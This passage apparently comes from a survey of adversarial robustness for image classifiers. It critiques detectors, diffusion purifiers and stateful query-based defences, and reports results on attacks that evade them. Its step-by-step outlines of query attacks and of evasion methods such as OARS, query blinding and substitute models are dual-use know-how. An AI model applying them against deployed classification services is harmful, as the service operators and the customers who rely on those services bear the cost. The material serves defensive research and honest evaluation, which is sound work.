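In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), Lapid, Dubin and Sipper report a much larger benefit from adaptive training. Their detector is a separate network that classifies each image as clean or attacked. After training on standard PGD attacks, it detected them perfectly, but the alternating and projected attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues evaded it almost every time. They then trained the detector for 20 more passes on images optimised to evade it. At 5% false positives and a radius of 16/255, the average success rate of the projected attack fell from 84% to 1% on CIFAR-10, and from 98% to about zero on house-number images and a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

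Tramèr's theorem gives a quick check on these results. The classifiers had an average clean error of about 7%, the detector had 5% false positives, and 1% of attacks succeeded, so robust accuracy with detection was at least 87% at 16/255. If the attacks were close to the worst case, the theorem implies that a slow classifier built from this detector would have 87% robust accuracy at 8/255, over 13 percentage points more than the best classifier on RobustBench.

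In the paper's results, attack success also generally fell as the radius grew, which is a common sign of a weak test. In one comparison, the defence withstood 99.2% of attacks at a radius of 0.01 and 99.8% at the larger radius of 8/255. Against some detectors on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, attacks at other radii succeeded up to 17% of the time. The detector may have learned to recognise large perturbations and missed some of the smaller ones.

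The attack's step size was 0.03, almost half the radius of 0.063, so the search could make only coarse adjustments. Its loss also stopped improving after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector had become robust, but the loss would also level off if the search were stuck. A convincing test would use smaller steps, several starting points and the best result from all smaller radii. Adaptive training probably did make the detector harder to fool, but the 1% figure doesn't measure how much harder.

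### Detectors for changing classifiers and whole batches

When developers replace a classifier, they also have to rebuild any detector that reads its inner layers. To reduce this work, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compresses values from several layers into a few short vectors and trains a detector on the relationships among them. For a new classifier, it keeps most of the detector and trains only the part that translates the new network's values into the old format. Under four attacks that targeted both classifier and detector, the transferred detector had a higher overall AUC than one trained from scratch, though training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce. These results are better evidence that the detector can be reused than that it is secure. It learns from PGD attacks on the classifier alone, and a higher AUC under adaptive attack doesn't guarantee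 that it catches a useful share of attacks with few false positives.

Testing many inputs together also makes imitation harder, since a group of attacked images may differ from clean ones even if each image looks normal. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean ones, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. One statistic measures how widely those values spread across the batch, and another how they vary when the defender adds noise to each image. To set the threshold, the defender mixes the two sets, repeatedly splits the mixture at random and records how much the halves differ. The rule provably flags at most 5% of clean batches if they come from the same source as the reference images, but a harmless change in what users send can also set off the alarm.

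The adaptive attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic the defender measures. The table gives the share of fully attacked CIFAR-10 batches that each method detected at a radius of 4/255.

| Statistic | Standard attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
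| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The spread statistic detected standard attacks perfectly but was the easiest to suppress. The combined test held up much better, and again caught every batch of 30 images. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is harder for an attack to suppress the response to noise while still fooling the classifier. The mimicry results are a reason for caution about this claim, because matching the inner-layer values of clean images, with and without noise, would attack both statistics at once.

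An attacker can also hide a few attacked images among many clean ones. In batches of 50 images under the standard attack, the combined test detected every batch that was 40% clean, 90% of those that were 60% clean and 35% of those that were 80% clean. At 80% clean, the ten attacked images in a batch went undetected about two times out of three, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. Larger batches would help the defender, but the attacker could then send a smaller share of attacked images. Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which images to reject.

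## Experiments on recovering the correct answer

A defender who rejects an attacked photograph still doesn't know what it shows. Recovery methods are designed to predict the correct label despite the attack. Because they label every input, testers can compare them directly with adversarially trained networks at the same perturbation radius.

### Searching for the most confident neighbour

Wu and colleagues tested the recovery method suggested by their separation theorem, in which the defender returns the label at the most confident point near the input. On CIFAR-10 the search has three steps:

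1. For each of the ten labels, run PGD from the input, within a radius ξ, to find the point that gives that label the highest probability.
2. Keep whichever of the ten points has the highest confidence.
3. Return the network's label at that point.

A more general version scores each point by its confidence minus λ times the distance, so a nearby point can score higher than a slightly more confident one farther away. Another variant returns the nearest point with a confidence of at least p.

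That last variant resembles minimum-distance decoding, the error-correction method in Tramèr's analogy, with the confident points as codewords. It replaces the exhaustive search of his slow classifier with a practical gradient search. Unlike decoding, the version that Wu and colleagues tested picks the most confident point instead of the nearest, so it chooses a very confident wrong answer at the edge of the search region over a closer, slightly less confident correct one.

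The test used the robust network of Mądry and colleagues and 1,000 images that it classified correctly. For each image and each of the nine wrong labels, a 1,000-step PGD attack raised the network's confidence in that label as much as possible. Most of the 9,000 attacks lowered the network's confidence in the correct label without changing its answer. The defender then ran ten 500-step searches on each attacked image, with a search radius equal to the attack radius.

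| Rank of the correct label after the search | 0.010, label changed | 0.010, label unchanged | 0.015, label changed | 0.015, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94 | 8,621 | 114 | 8,511 |
| Second | 208 | 27 | 260 | 20 |
| Lower | 50 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Not found | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 352 | 8,648 | 469 | 8,531 |

At a radius of 0.010, the search corrected 94 of the 352 changed labels, or 27%, but made 27 of the 8,648 still-correct predictions wrong. The share of attacked images with the correct label rose from 96.1% to 96.8%. At a radius of 0.015, it rose from 94.8% to 95.8%.

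These small gains probably overstate the benefit. An attacker needs only one of the nine wrong labels to work, so the search protects an image only if it corrects every changed label for that image. Wu and colleagues found wrong answers for 11% of images in the rejection test at radius 0.010. If the proportion was similar here, the 352 changed labels belong to about 110 images, or roughly three each.

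Wu and colleagues stress that the correct label came first or second in 99.4% of cases at the smaller radius, but most of those images had never lost their correct label. Among images whose label had changed, the figure was 86%, and the correct label may already have been the network's second choice before the search.

The attacks also ignored the defender's search, maximizing the network's confidence at the attacked image rather than at the point where the search would end. An attacker who knows about the search can look for a confident error up to η + ξ from the clean image, where η is the attack radius and ξ is the search radius, and submit a point between the two from which the search can reach the error. With both radii at 0.010, the attacker can use errors up to 0.020 away. In the rejection test, 90%-confident errors were found at that distance for 14.7% of images, compared with 2.2%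 at 0.010. Not all of those errors would fool the defender, since the search might also reach a point where the network is even more confident in the correct label, but the published test provides little evidence about how well recovery works against this attacker.

### Recovery that trusts the network's own answer

A high-confidence attack moves an input far into the wrong class's region, where the network's scores tend to lead further from the correct class. A defender who relies on those scores will usually confirm the error.

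The anti-adversary defence of Alfarra and colleagues (2022) takes the label the network has already chosen, alters the image with two gradient steps to raise the network's confidence in that label, and classifies the altered image. If an attack has made the network label a truck as a frog, the defence makes the network more confident that the truck is a frog. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that raising confidence in a label doesn't change the label, so the defence cannot correct errors, apart from rare numerical accidents.

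Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy for their defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the defence, the network is highly confident almost everywhere, so the loss is nearly flat and PGD has no useful gradient. Attacks that use the output probabilities have the same difficulty. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries, and found 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the defence. When they generated adversarial examples on the undefended network and tested them on both networks, accuracy was 63.7% for each.

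The original evaluation included label-only attacks, which left accuracy at 86.0% with or without the defence. The network's accuracy on clean images was 88.0%, so those attacks barely worked, perhaps because they needed more queries.

### Nine defences that adapt to each input

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, including the anti-adversary. Each defence runs an iterative procedure for every new input, altering either the image or the network's internal values. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, or 2/255 in the second row. Time is relative to the same network without the defence.

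| What the defence does | Time | Reported | Measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural-ODE layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects inner-layer values | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Lowers confidence in every class | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the chosen class (anti-adversary) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
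| Takes a gradient step on a learned objective | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alters the image until a detector finds it clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Compares copies of the image with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the defences started from a robust network. Four of them made it less robust, and the anti-adversary made no difference. Some of the drops were only a point or two, so it is safer to conclude that these defences gave no benefit than that they did harm. For example, the defence that lowers confidence in every class made one robust network 2 points less robust but left two others almost unchanged.

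That defence relies on the opposite assumption to the anti-adversary. Its designers expected wrong answers to have steeper gradients, so that an attack on all classes at once would change a wrong answer sooner than a correct one. This held for attacks on the undefended network, but not when Croce and colleagues ran their attack through a shortened version of the defence, with 5 steps instead of 20.

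The seventh defence turns a detector into a recovery method by changing the image to make the detector as unlikely as possible to flag it. On house-number images at 12/255, this raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. But the starting network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues obtained more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training.

The developers of the second defence had argued that attacking it directly was infeasible because the attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole correction procedure. Croce and colleagues instead let the defence compute its corrections, held those fixed, and took the gradient of the final classification only. The reported robust accuracy was 50%, but they could reproduce only 34.5%. Their crude approximation lowered this to 9.5%, and a stronger variant of PGD lowered it further to 5.6%.

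Only the last defence in the table added much robustness to a network that had none, and its 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieves without the extra computation.

### How transferred attacks mislead

Several of the nine original evaluations tested the full defence on adversarial images made to fool the undefended network. This can be a good test, but only if the images are strong attacks, which they weren't for the neural-ODE defence.

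A neural ODE is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. This defence attaches one to a robust network and uses equations with stable solutions, so that a small disturbance of the layer's input should die away. The tests partly used images from AutoAttack, which returns the clean image when it fails. The robust network withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the images it returned had no perturbation. The others had generally only just crossed the decision boundary, so a small change to the network could easily undo the attack.

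With these images, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% for the full defence, an apparent gain of 7 points. They then ran a variant of PGD for 100 steps on every image to maximize the loss, and kept the result even if the robust network still answered correctly. The defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the network's own. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the same change of attack lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 58.2%, compared with 59.1% for the network alone.

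A recovery step can misclassify perturbed images that the original network classified correctly, because many of them lie close to the decision boundary. The defence that compares an image with others had the same problem. Its robust accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's images, 63.9% on stronger transferred attacks and 58.4% when Croce and colleagues attacked it directly. They recommend also testing the defence on images that failed to fool the original network, running label-only attacks on both the network and the full defence, and then building an attack for the full defence.

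Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, used only transferred attacks. They trained a network to estimate the perturbation in an image so that the defender could subtract it. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 79.5% accuracy on clean images, 19.4% on attacked images and 63.7% after the subtraction. On ImageNet, three classifiers had between 51% and 54% accuracy after the subtraction.

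The estimator was trained on the same three attack methods used in the test, and it seems to detect the texture that each method leaves. The detector that Dong and colleagues built on its output did no better than guessing on PGD images when it was trained only on Carlini and Wagner's attack. Since the estimator is an ordinary network, an attacker could also run PGD through the subtraction step. This attack was not tested, so the recovered accuracies apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

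### Purification with diffusion models

The most studied recovery method today uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the standard version, DiffPure:

1. Mix the input with random noise: x′ = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
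3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then redraws a natural image of the same object. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an attack of 8/255 moves each value by only 0.06. But the noise largely cancels out when a linear classifier sums over the pixels, as in the earlier example. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the attack would still move the logit about ten times as far as the noise does. The defence therefore depends on what the diffusion model draws.

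Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate noise level.

It is also doubtful that purification removes the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers and concluded that purifiers, unlike adversarially trained networks, are robust because their randomness makes it hard to find a good direction of attack.

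### The dispute over how to attack purifiers

To attack a purifier with PGD, the attacker has to compute gradients through dozens or hundreds of runs of the diffusion model, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Researchers have tried several ways around this. BPDA treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed a surrogate process that uses fewer and longer denoising steps. Checkpointing gives exact gradients in principle by saving the intermediate images and recomputing each step when the attacker needs its gradient.

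In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier checkpointing code. In one case, rounding could make the diffusion model run at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes. Other code averaged too few random purifications or left out part of the gradient.

They also objected to testing an attacked image with a single purification. Suppose 20% of an image's purified copies get the wrong label. One test will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. If the defender instead purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote, a wrong label wins less than 1% of the time. The appropriate count depends on the service. A login system may block a user after ten failures, while a spammer can usually keep trying.

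The table shows how much these choices matter for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers differ somewhat between rows.

| Gradient | The attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | one purified copy is wrong | 81.4% |
| An earlier attempt at full gradients | one purified copy is wrong | 62.1% |
| Corrected | one purified copy is wrong | 48.1% |
| Corrected | any of ten copies is wrong | 17.2% |
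| Corrected | the majority vote of ten is wrong | 39.5% |

*ADBM* (2024) independently measured 45.8% for DiffPure with full gradients, close to the third row.

Researchers also disagree about how the attacker should use the gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all random purifications misleads the search, and that the attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues re-ran that attack with corrected gradients. Against DiffPure with majority voting, its result differed from the averaged attack's by only 3 images out of 256. Against a second purifier it did worse, leaving 25.4% robust accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the averaged attack.

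Some developers treat the difficulty of computing gradients as a strength. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a blurring step whose code blocks gradients from reaching the attacker, and attributes a significant gain in white-box robustness to this. But a white-box attacker can rewrite that code, so the gain comes from the kind of gradient obfuscation that BPDA was designed to defeat.

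Missing gradients can make a defense seem far more robust than it is. The MimicDiffusion purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attacker needs second derivatives to calculate how the image affects the output. Standard software doesn't compute these by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% under majority voting, and 2.7% when one misclassified copy out of 128 counted as a successful attack.

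### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Majority voting resists attacks that change each pixel separately, because the purifier's noise tends to mask such changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, and limited it by a measure of perceived similarity instead of an ℓ∞ radius. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 purified copies, and zero on ImageNet with a vote over 8. These figures aren't comparable with those for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, since the attack may change some pixels by more than that. Adding an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, and robust accuracy was 0.8%.

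Attacking a purifier can still take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a 9-step purifier that ran for two days on two high-end graphics cards, even though it started from only 64 correctly classified images. After 100 iterations, worst-case robustness was 14.1%, or 9 of the 64 images.

An attacker may not need the target purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran PGD at a radius of 4/255 through a low-compute purifier with three denoising steps, then ran the resulting ImageNet images through eight other purifiers. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

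| Target purifier | Attack that ignores purification | Attack through the cheap purifier |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| SSNI, which sets the noise level for each image | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| ContrastDiff, the most resistant | 5.0% | 58.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. The choice of substitute mattered, since attacks through a simple blurring filter succeeded on only 7.4% of images against DiffPure. All the systems shared one ordinarily trained classifier, which the attacker knew, so the experiment tests the effect of hiding the purifier but not the whole system. Wang and colleagues found that purifiers rarely return a perturbed image to its original. They mostly smooth it in a consistent way and leave similar parts of the image sensitive, which would explain why one attack works on so many purifiers.

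*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for purification. The defender denoises the image twice at each step, once after adding a lot of noise and once after adding a little. The first result, c, is smooth and keeps few traces of an attack, while the second, f, keeps more detail. The defender moves the image towards c + γ(f − c) and repeats. With γ = 1.5, a pixel at 0.4 in c and 0.5 in f has a target of 0.55.

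TARO, used with an ordinarily trained classifier, had 88.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack that approximated the gradient. This is almost 15 points above the best network on RobustBench. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full procedure on 128 images, robust accuracy fell to 71.1%. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5%, and had 90.1% under the attack that changes neighbouring pixels together.

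There are reasons to expect lower figures from later attacks. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* had already found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaging against purifiers. Basic TARO's robust accuracy was also oddly low at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. It was 69.2%, much lower than at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, whereas the other purifiers in the comparison had higher accuracy at the ℓ2 radius. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each colour value by about 0.009, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Many of the successful ℓ2 attacks were therefore probably allowed under the ℓ∞ limit too, but the ℓ∞ search missed them. Wesego and Rooshenas instead attribute the difference to the smoother distortions of ℓ2 attacks, which they say are harder to correct.

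### Whether more computation at test time helps

Recovery methods use extra computation on each input. Among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues evaluated, the amount of extra computation was unrelated to the gain in robustness. The slowest took 518 times the normal running time and ended with 3.7% robust accuracy.

*ADBM* varied the number of denoising steps in DiffPure and kept everything else the same. With deterministic denoising, robust accuracy was 41.4% with one step and 41.2% with 100. With random denoising, it rose from 31.3% with 5 steps to 45.8% with 100, but clean accuracy also rose, from 68.8% to 90.5%. Much of the gain in robust accuracy probably came from the higher quality of the purified images.

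Kassis and colleagues report that voting over more purified copies helps against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, though it didn't stop their own attack. The guarantee from randomised smoothing also requires extra computation, with thousands of noisy copies per image, and covers only small ℓ2 changes.

Extra computation during training has worked better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a project that enlarged both the network and the dataset for adversarial training and gained more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy on ImageNet.

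*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that white-box image attacks became harder when models that answer questions about images in words used more computation per answer. A lightly hardened model benefited clearly at a perturbation radius of 16/255 but little at a larger one. The experiment counted how many PGD steps an attack needed and stopped at 100, so it measures the attacker's effort more than the model's accuracy under the worst attack. By contrast, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning consistently made language models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps.

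## Experiments with attackers who can only send queries

A company that offers its classifier as an online service can keep the model's parameters secret. Outsiders then can't compute gradients and can only send images and see the outputs. But each output gives an attacker a little information about the model, and with enough outputs the attacker can craft adversarial images without gradients.

### What each answer reveals

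If the service returns class probabilities, an attacker who estimates the gradient by changing one colour value at a time needs 3,072 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. An attack called NES (natural evolution strategies) instead changes all the values at once in n random directions u₁ to uₙ:

∇L ≈ (1/(σn)) Σ L(x + σuᵢ)·uᵢ

The attacker queries the model at points in different directions from the input, then sums those directions, giving more weight to the ones that raise the loss. This sum is a rough estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses to run PGD. Attackers who want a high-confidence error can also read the confidence directly from the model's response to each query.

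If the service returns only a label, the attacker can estimate a probability by counting. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tests a version of NES in which the attacker sends 50 slightly noisy copies of an image. If the service labels 35 of them "frog", the estimated probability of "frog" is 70%, give or take about 6 points. With four random directions, each gradient estimate takes 200 queries.

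Like the network's own confidence, this share tends to rise as the image moves away from the decision boundary. It stops being useful once all 50 copies get the same label, because the attacker can then tell only that the true share is probably above 94%. The attacker then needs larger noise. NES still worked reasonably well with noise 64 times the default size.

Other attacks search for the decision boundary directly. The attacker starts with a genuine image of another class and runs a binary search along the straight line between it and the original image. Each query halves the segment that could contain the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then takes small sideways steps that keep the wrong label, and moves closer to the original image whenever possible.

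If the attacker can see rejections, the same search can target the detector as well as the classifier. The attacker counts a query as a success only if the service accepts the image and gives it the wrong label. The search can still start from a genuine image of another class. If the detector is a 90% confidence threshold, the attacker learns from each decision whether the confidence is above 90%, even if the service never reports a number. The attacker can then estimate more finely how close an image is to rejection by measuring the share of its noisy copies that the service accepts.

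### How many queries an attack needs

Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two label-only attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong class within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. NES needed 325,200 queries on average, and a boundary-following attack needed 14,700.

Attackers who accept any wrong class need far fewer queries. RayS, the label-only attack that exposed the weakness of the anti-adversary defence, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and measures how large that amount must be before the label changes. It then reverses the direction for one block of pixels at a time and keeps each reversal that reduces the amount needed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting point, without using any queries, by choosing noise with a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to the image's.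 Its attack then reverses groups of pixels that already move in the same direction.

The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.05. HopSkipJump is an older attack that estimates the direction of the boundary from labels.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |

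At the same radius, the new attack changed the answers of four commercial image-labelling services for 75% to 100% of images, and successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. It succeeded less often against adversarially trained networks, where the best version fooled the classifier within 1,000 queries on 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5% of ImageNet images.

### Looking for attacks in a sequence of queries

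Query attacks send many similar images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed stateful detection, which examines a user's history instead of a single input:

1. A small network, the similarity encoder, turns each query into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it.
2. The service stores these numbers for each account.
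3. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its history.

The threshold was set so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger a detection if one user sent them all. This is a stricter limit on false alarms than most single-image detectors use, but it still allows about 50 in 50,000 ordinary queries, and each one could lead to a customer losing an account.

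The detector caught the boundary-following attack 288 times per adversarial example and NES 6,377 times, or about once every 51 queries. An attacker would need a new account after each detection. For example, a 10,000-query attack with a ban every 50 queries needs 200 accounts. The queries cost $15 at a typical price of $1.50 per thousand. The accounts add $20 if each costs 10 cents, but $1,000 if each requires a $5 phone number.

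This protection shrinks as attacks become more efficient. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran newer attacks against the same detector. SurFree succeeded every time, with an average of 146 queries and 3 accounts. Square, which uses the classifier's output probabilities, succeeded 98% of the time with 67 queries and 2 accounts. The defender can't easily ban users sooner, because comparing each query with fewer than 50 neighbours would require lowering the threshold or accepting more false alarms.

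### Disguising the queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried to evade their own detector with query blinding, in which the attacker alters each image before sending it so that the queries look different from one another but the answers remain informative. With random brightness changes, label-only NES succeeded 55% of the time, with 264 detections per success. The most effective method altered the images with a network trained to produce varied images that keep their label. With this method, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections per success.

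Disguising the queries more heavily makes the classifier's answers less accurate, so the attack needs more queries and the detector has more chances to catch it. Brightness changes cut the boundary-following attack's success rate from 100% to 2% because they made its estimates of the boundary's location wrong.

### Blacklight

Banning an account does little to stop an attacker who has many. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all users and rejects it if it is similar to one of them, without banning anyone. To make this fast, Blacklight rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 50, cuts the image into short windows and computes a hash of each window. A hash is a scrambled code that is the same for identical windows but reveals nothing about their contents. The service keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query if about half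 of them match those of an earlier image.

Blacklight detected most attacks within six queries. When it rejected every query that it flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept going.

The rounding also explains its weakness. Suppose pixel values are independent and spread evenly, and each window has 20 of them, as in the CIFAR-10 version. If every value changes by one brightness level out of 255, each has a 1 in 50 chance of rounding differently, so a window keeps its hash 67% of the time. If the change is three levels, only 29% of windows keep their hash, and the two images no longer count as similar. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are less independent, but a radius of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 levels. An attacker who sends slightly more varied queries may therefore go undetected.

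### Using rejections to tune the attack

Feng and colleagues found the necessary amount of variation by watching which queries the service rejected. Their method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), can be added to existing attacks:

1. Send 20 noisy copies of an image and count the rejections.
2. If there are too many, increase the noise. Otherwise, reduce it.
3. After about ten rounds, settle on the smallest noise that the service usually accepts.
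4. Run the attack with this noise, and replace any query that the service still rejects with a new random one.

The attacker tunes the step size and the boundary search in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 images against Blacklight.

| Attack | Answers used | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Average queries with OARS |
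|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, chosen wrong class | probabilities | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square, any wrong class | probabilities | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen wrong class | labels | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| Boundary-following, any wrong class | labels | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |
| SurFree, any wrong class | labels | 0% | 81% | 145 |

Without a defence, NES needed about 900 queries on the same kind of network, so Blacklight raised the cost of the attack by roughly 70%, or less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for a label-only attack that tried to make the classifier assign ImageNet images to a chosen class.

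Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. With Blacklight and a second detector combined, the Square attack still succeeded 95% of the time, because the attacker treats the combination as one detector with a single reject signal.

### Catching attacks without rejecting customers

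In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on the share of these noisy queries that a defender can catch. The limit is the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than a certain length. That length is the average distance between two ordinary images, multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the detector's measure of similarity tracks real distance, and divided by the share of ordinary images that pass. Tolerating fewer false positives lowers the limit by shortening this length, and larger noise also lowers it.

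The bound is too loose to help a defender choose a threshold. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% changes the length by less than 1%. The limit also matters only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs, and noise that large would hide the image completely.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA, mostly on a million ordinary images per dataset. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary images. On ImageNet, both detectors did much worse once the noise had a standard deviation above 1% of the brightness range. OARS exploits this by using noise large enough to evade the detector but small enough that the classifier's answers stay useful.

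### Defences from 2024 to 2026

Newer detectors look for patterns across many queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack then forms a branching tree, because the attacker samples around one point, moves a step and samples again. The method uses a statistical test and a small neural network to detect patterns that look like an attack. OARS succeeded 4.1% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight. The new detector's false positive rate was 0.04%. The adaptive tests used query blinding and OARS, which are designed to avoid similarity between individual queries but not to disguise the shape of the tree, so an attack aimed at this defence might do much better.

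Blacklight now fails against simpler methods. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the changes their attack makes between queries. The attack then succeeded on 41% to 43% of ImageNet photographs within 100 queries, and Blacklight detected none of the attempts. Without the noise, Blacklight detected more than three quarters of the attempts.

Lee, Fang and Chang proposed a two-stage detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026). The first stage finds groups of similar queries. It rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does and uses secret random numbers to vary how each pixel is rounded. The second stage checks whether the model's probabilities follow a trend over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift, while those for similar security-camera frames should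 vary without a pattern. In one test, Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 harmless camera sequences per dataset, while the new detector flagged none and still caught all 100 attack sequences.

Lee and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can succeed against their detector only by adding so much noise that the result is useless. The evidence for this is weak. They tested two OARS attacks on 20 images per dataset with a limit of 50,000 queries, and neither attack succeeded on any image, which contradicts the claim that attacks succeed with heavy noise. The noise OARS selected also wasn't very heavy, with a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels for the boundary-following attack on CIFAR-10. This noise is also part of the probing queries and needn't remain in the final image.

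The same two attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured 82% and 98%. The two teams used different networks, but a gap that large suggests the attacks weren't working properly in the newer test. Because they failed even against a detector that OARS is known to beat, their failure against the new one is weak evidence that it can stop OARS.

The test also covered only the first stage, and nobody tried to hide the trend that the second stage looks for. When estimating a gradient, an attacker can choose a set of noisy copies in advance and send them in any order, mixed with queries for other attacks. That might remove much of the trend. Lee and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a successful attack.

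### Avoiding most queries with a substitute model

Stateful detectors can't see work that the attacker does offline on a similar model, called a substitute. Only the finished images reach the target.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) compared two ways to train the substitute. One uses public images with their original labels and needs no queries. The other sends the images to the target and trains the substitute on the outputs, so it learns to copy the defence's behaviour too. They tested nine defences, including the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

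Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 50,000 queries and cost about $75 at the price above. The photographs are unrelated, so a stateful detector would flag them no more often than any customer's queries. The attacker also has to label them only once, so an attacker who makes 10,000 adversarial examples would use an average of five labelling queries for each, plus one to submit it.

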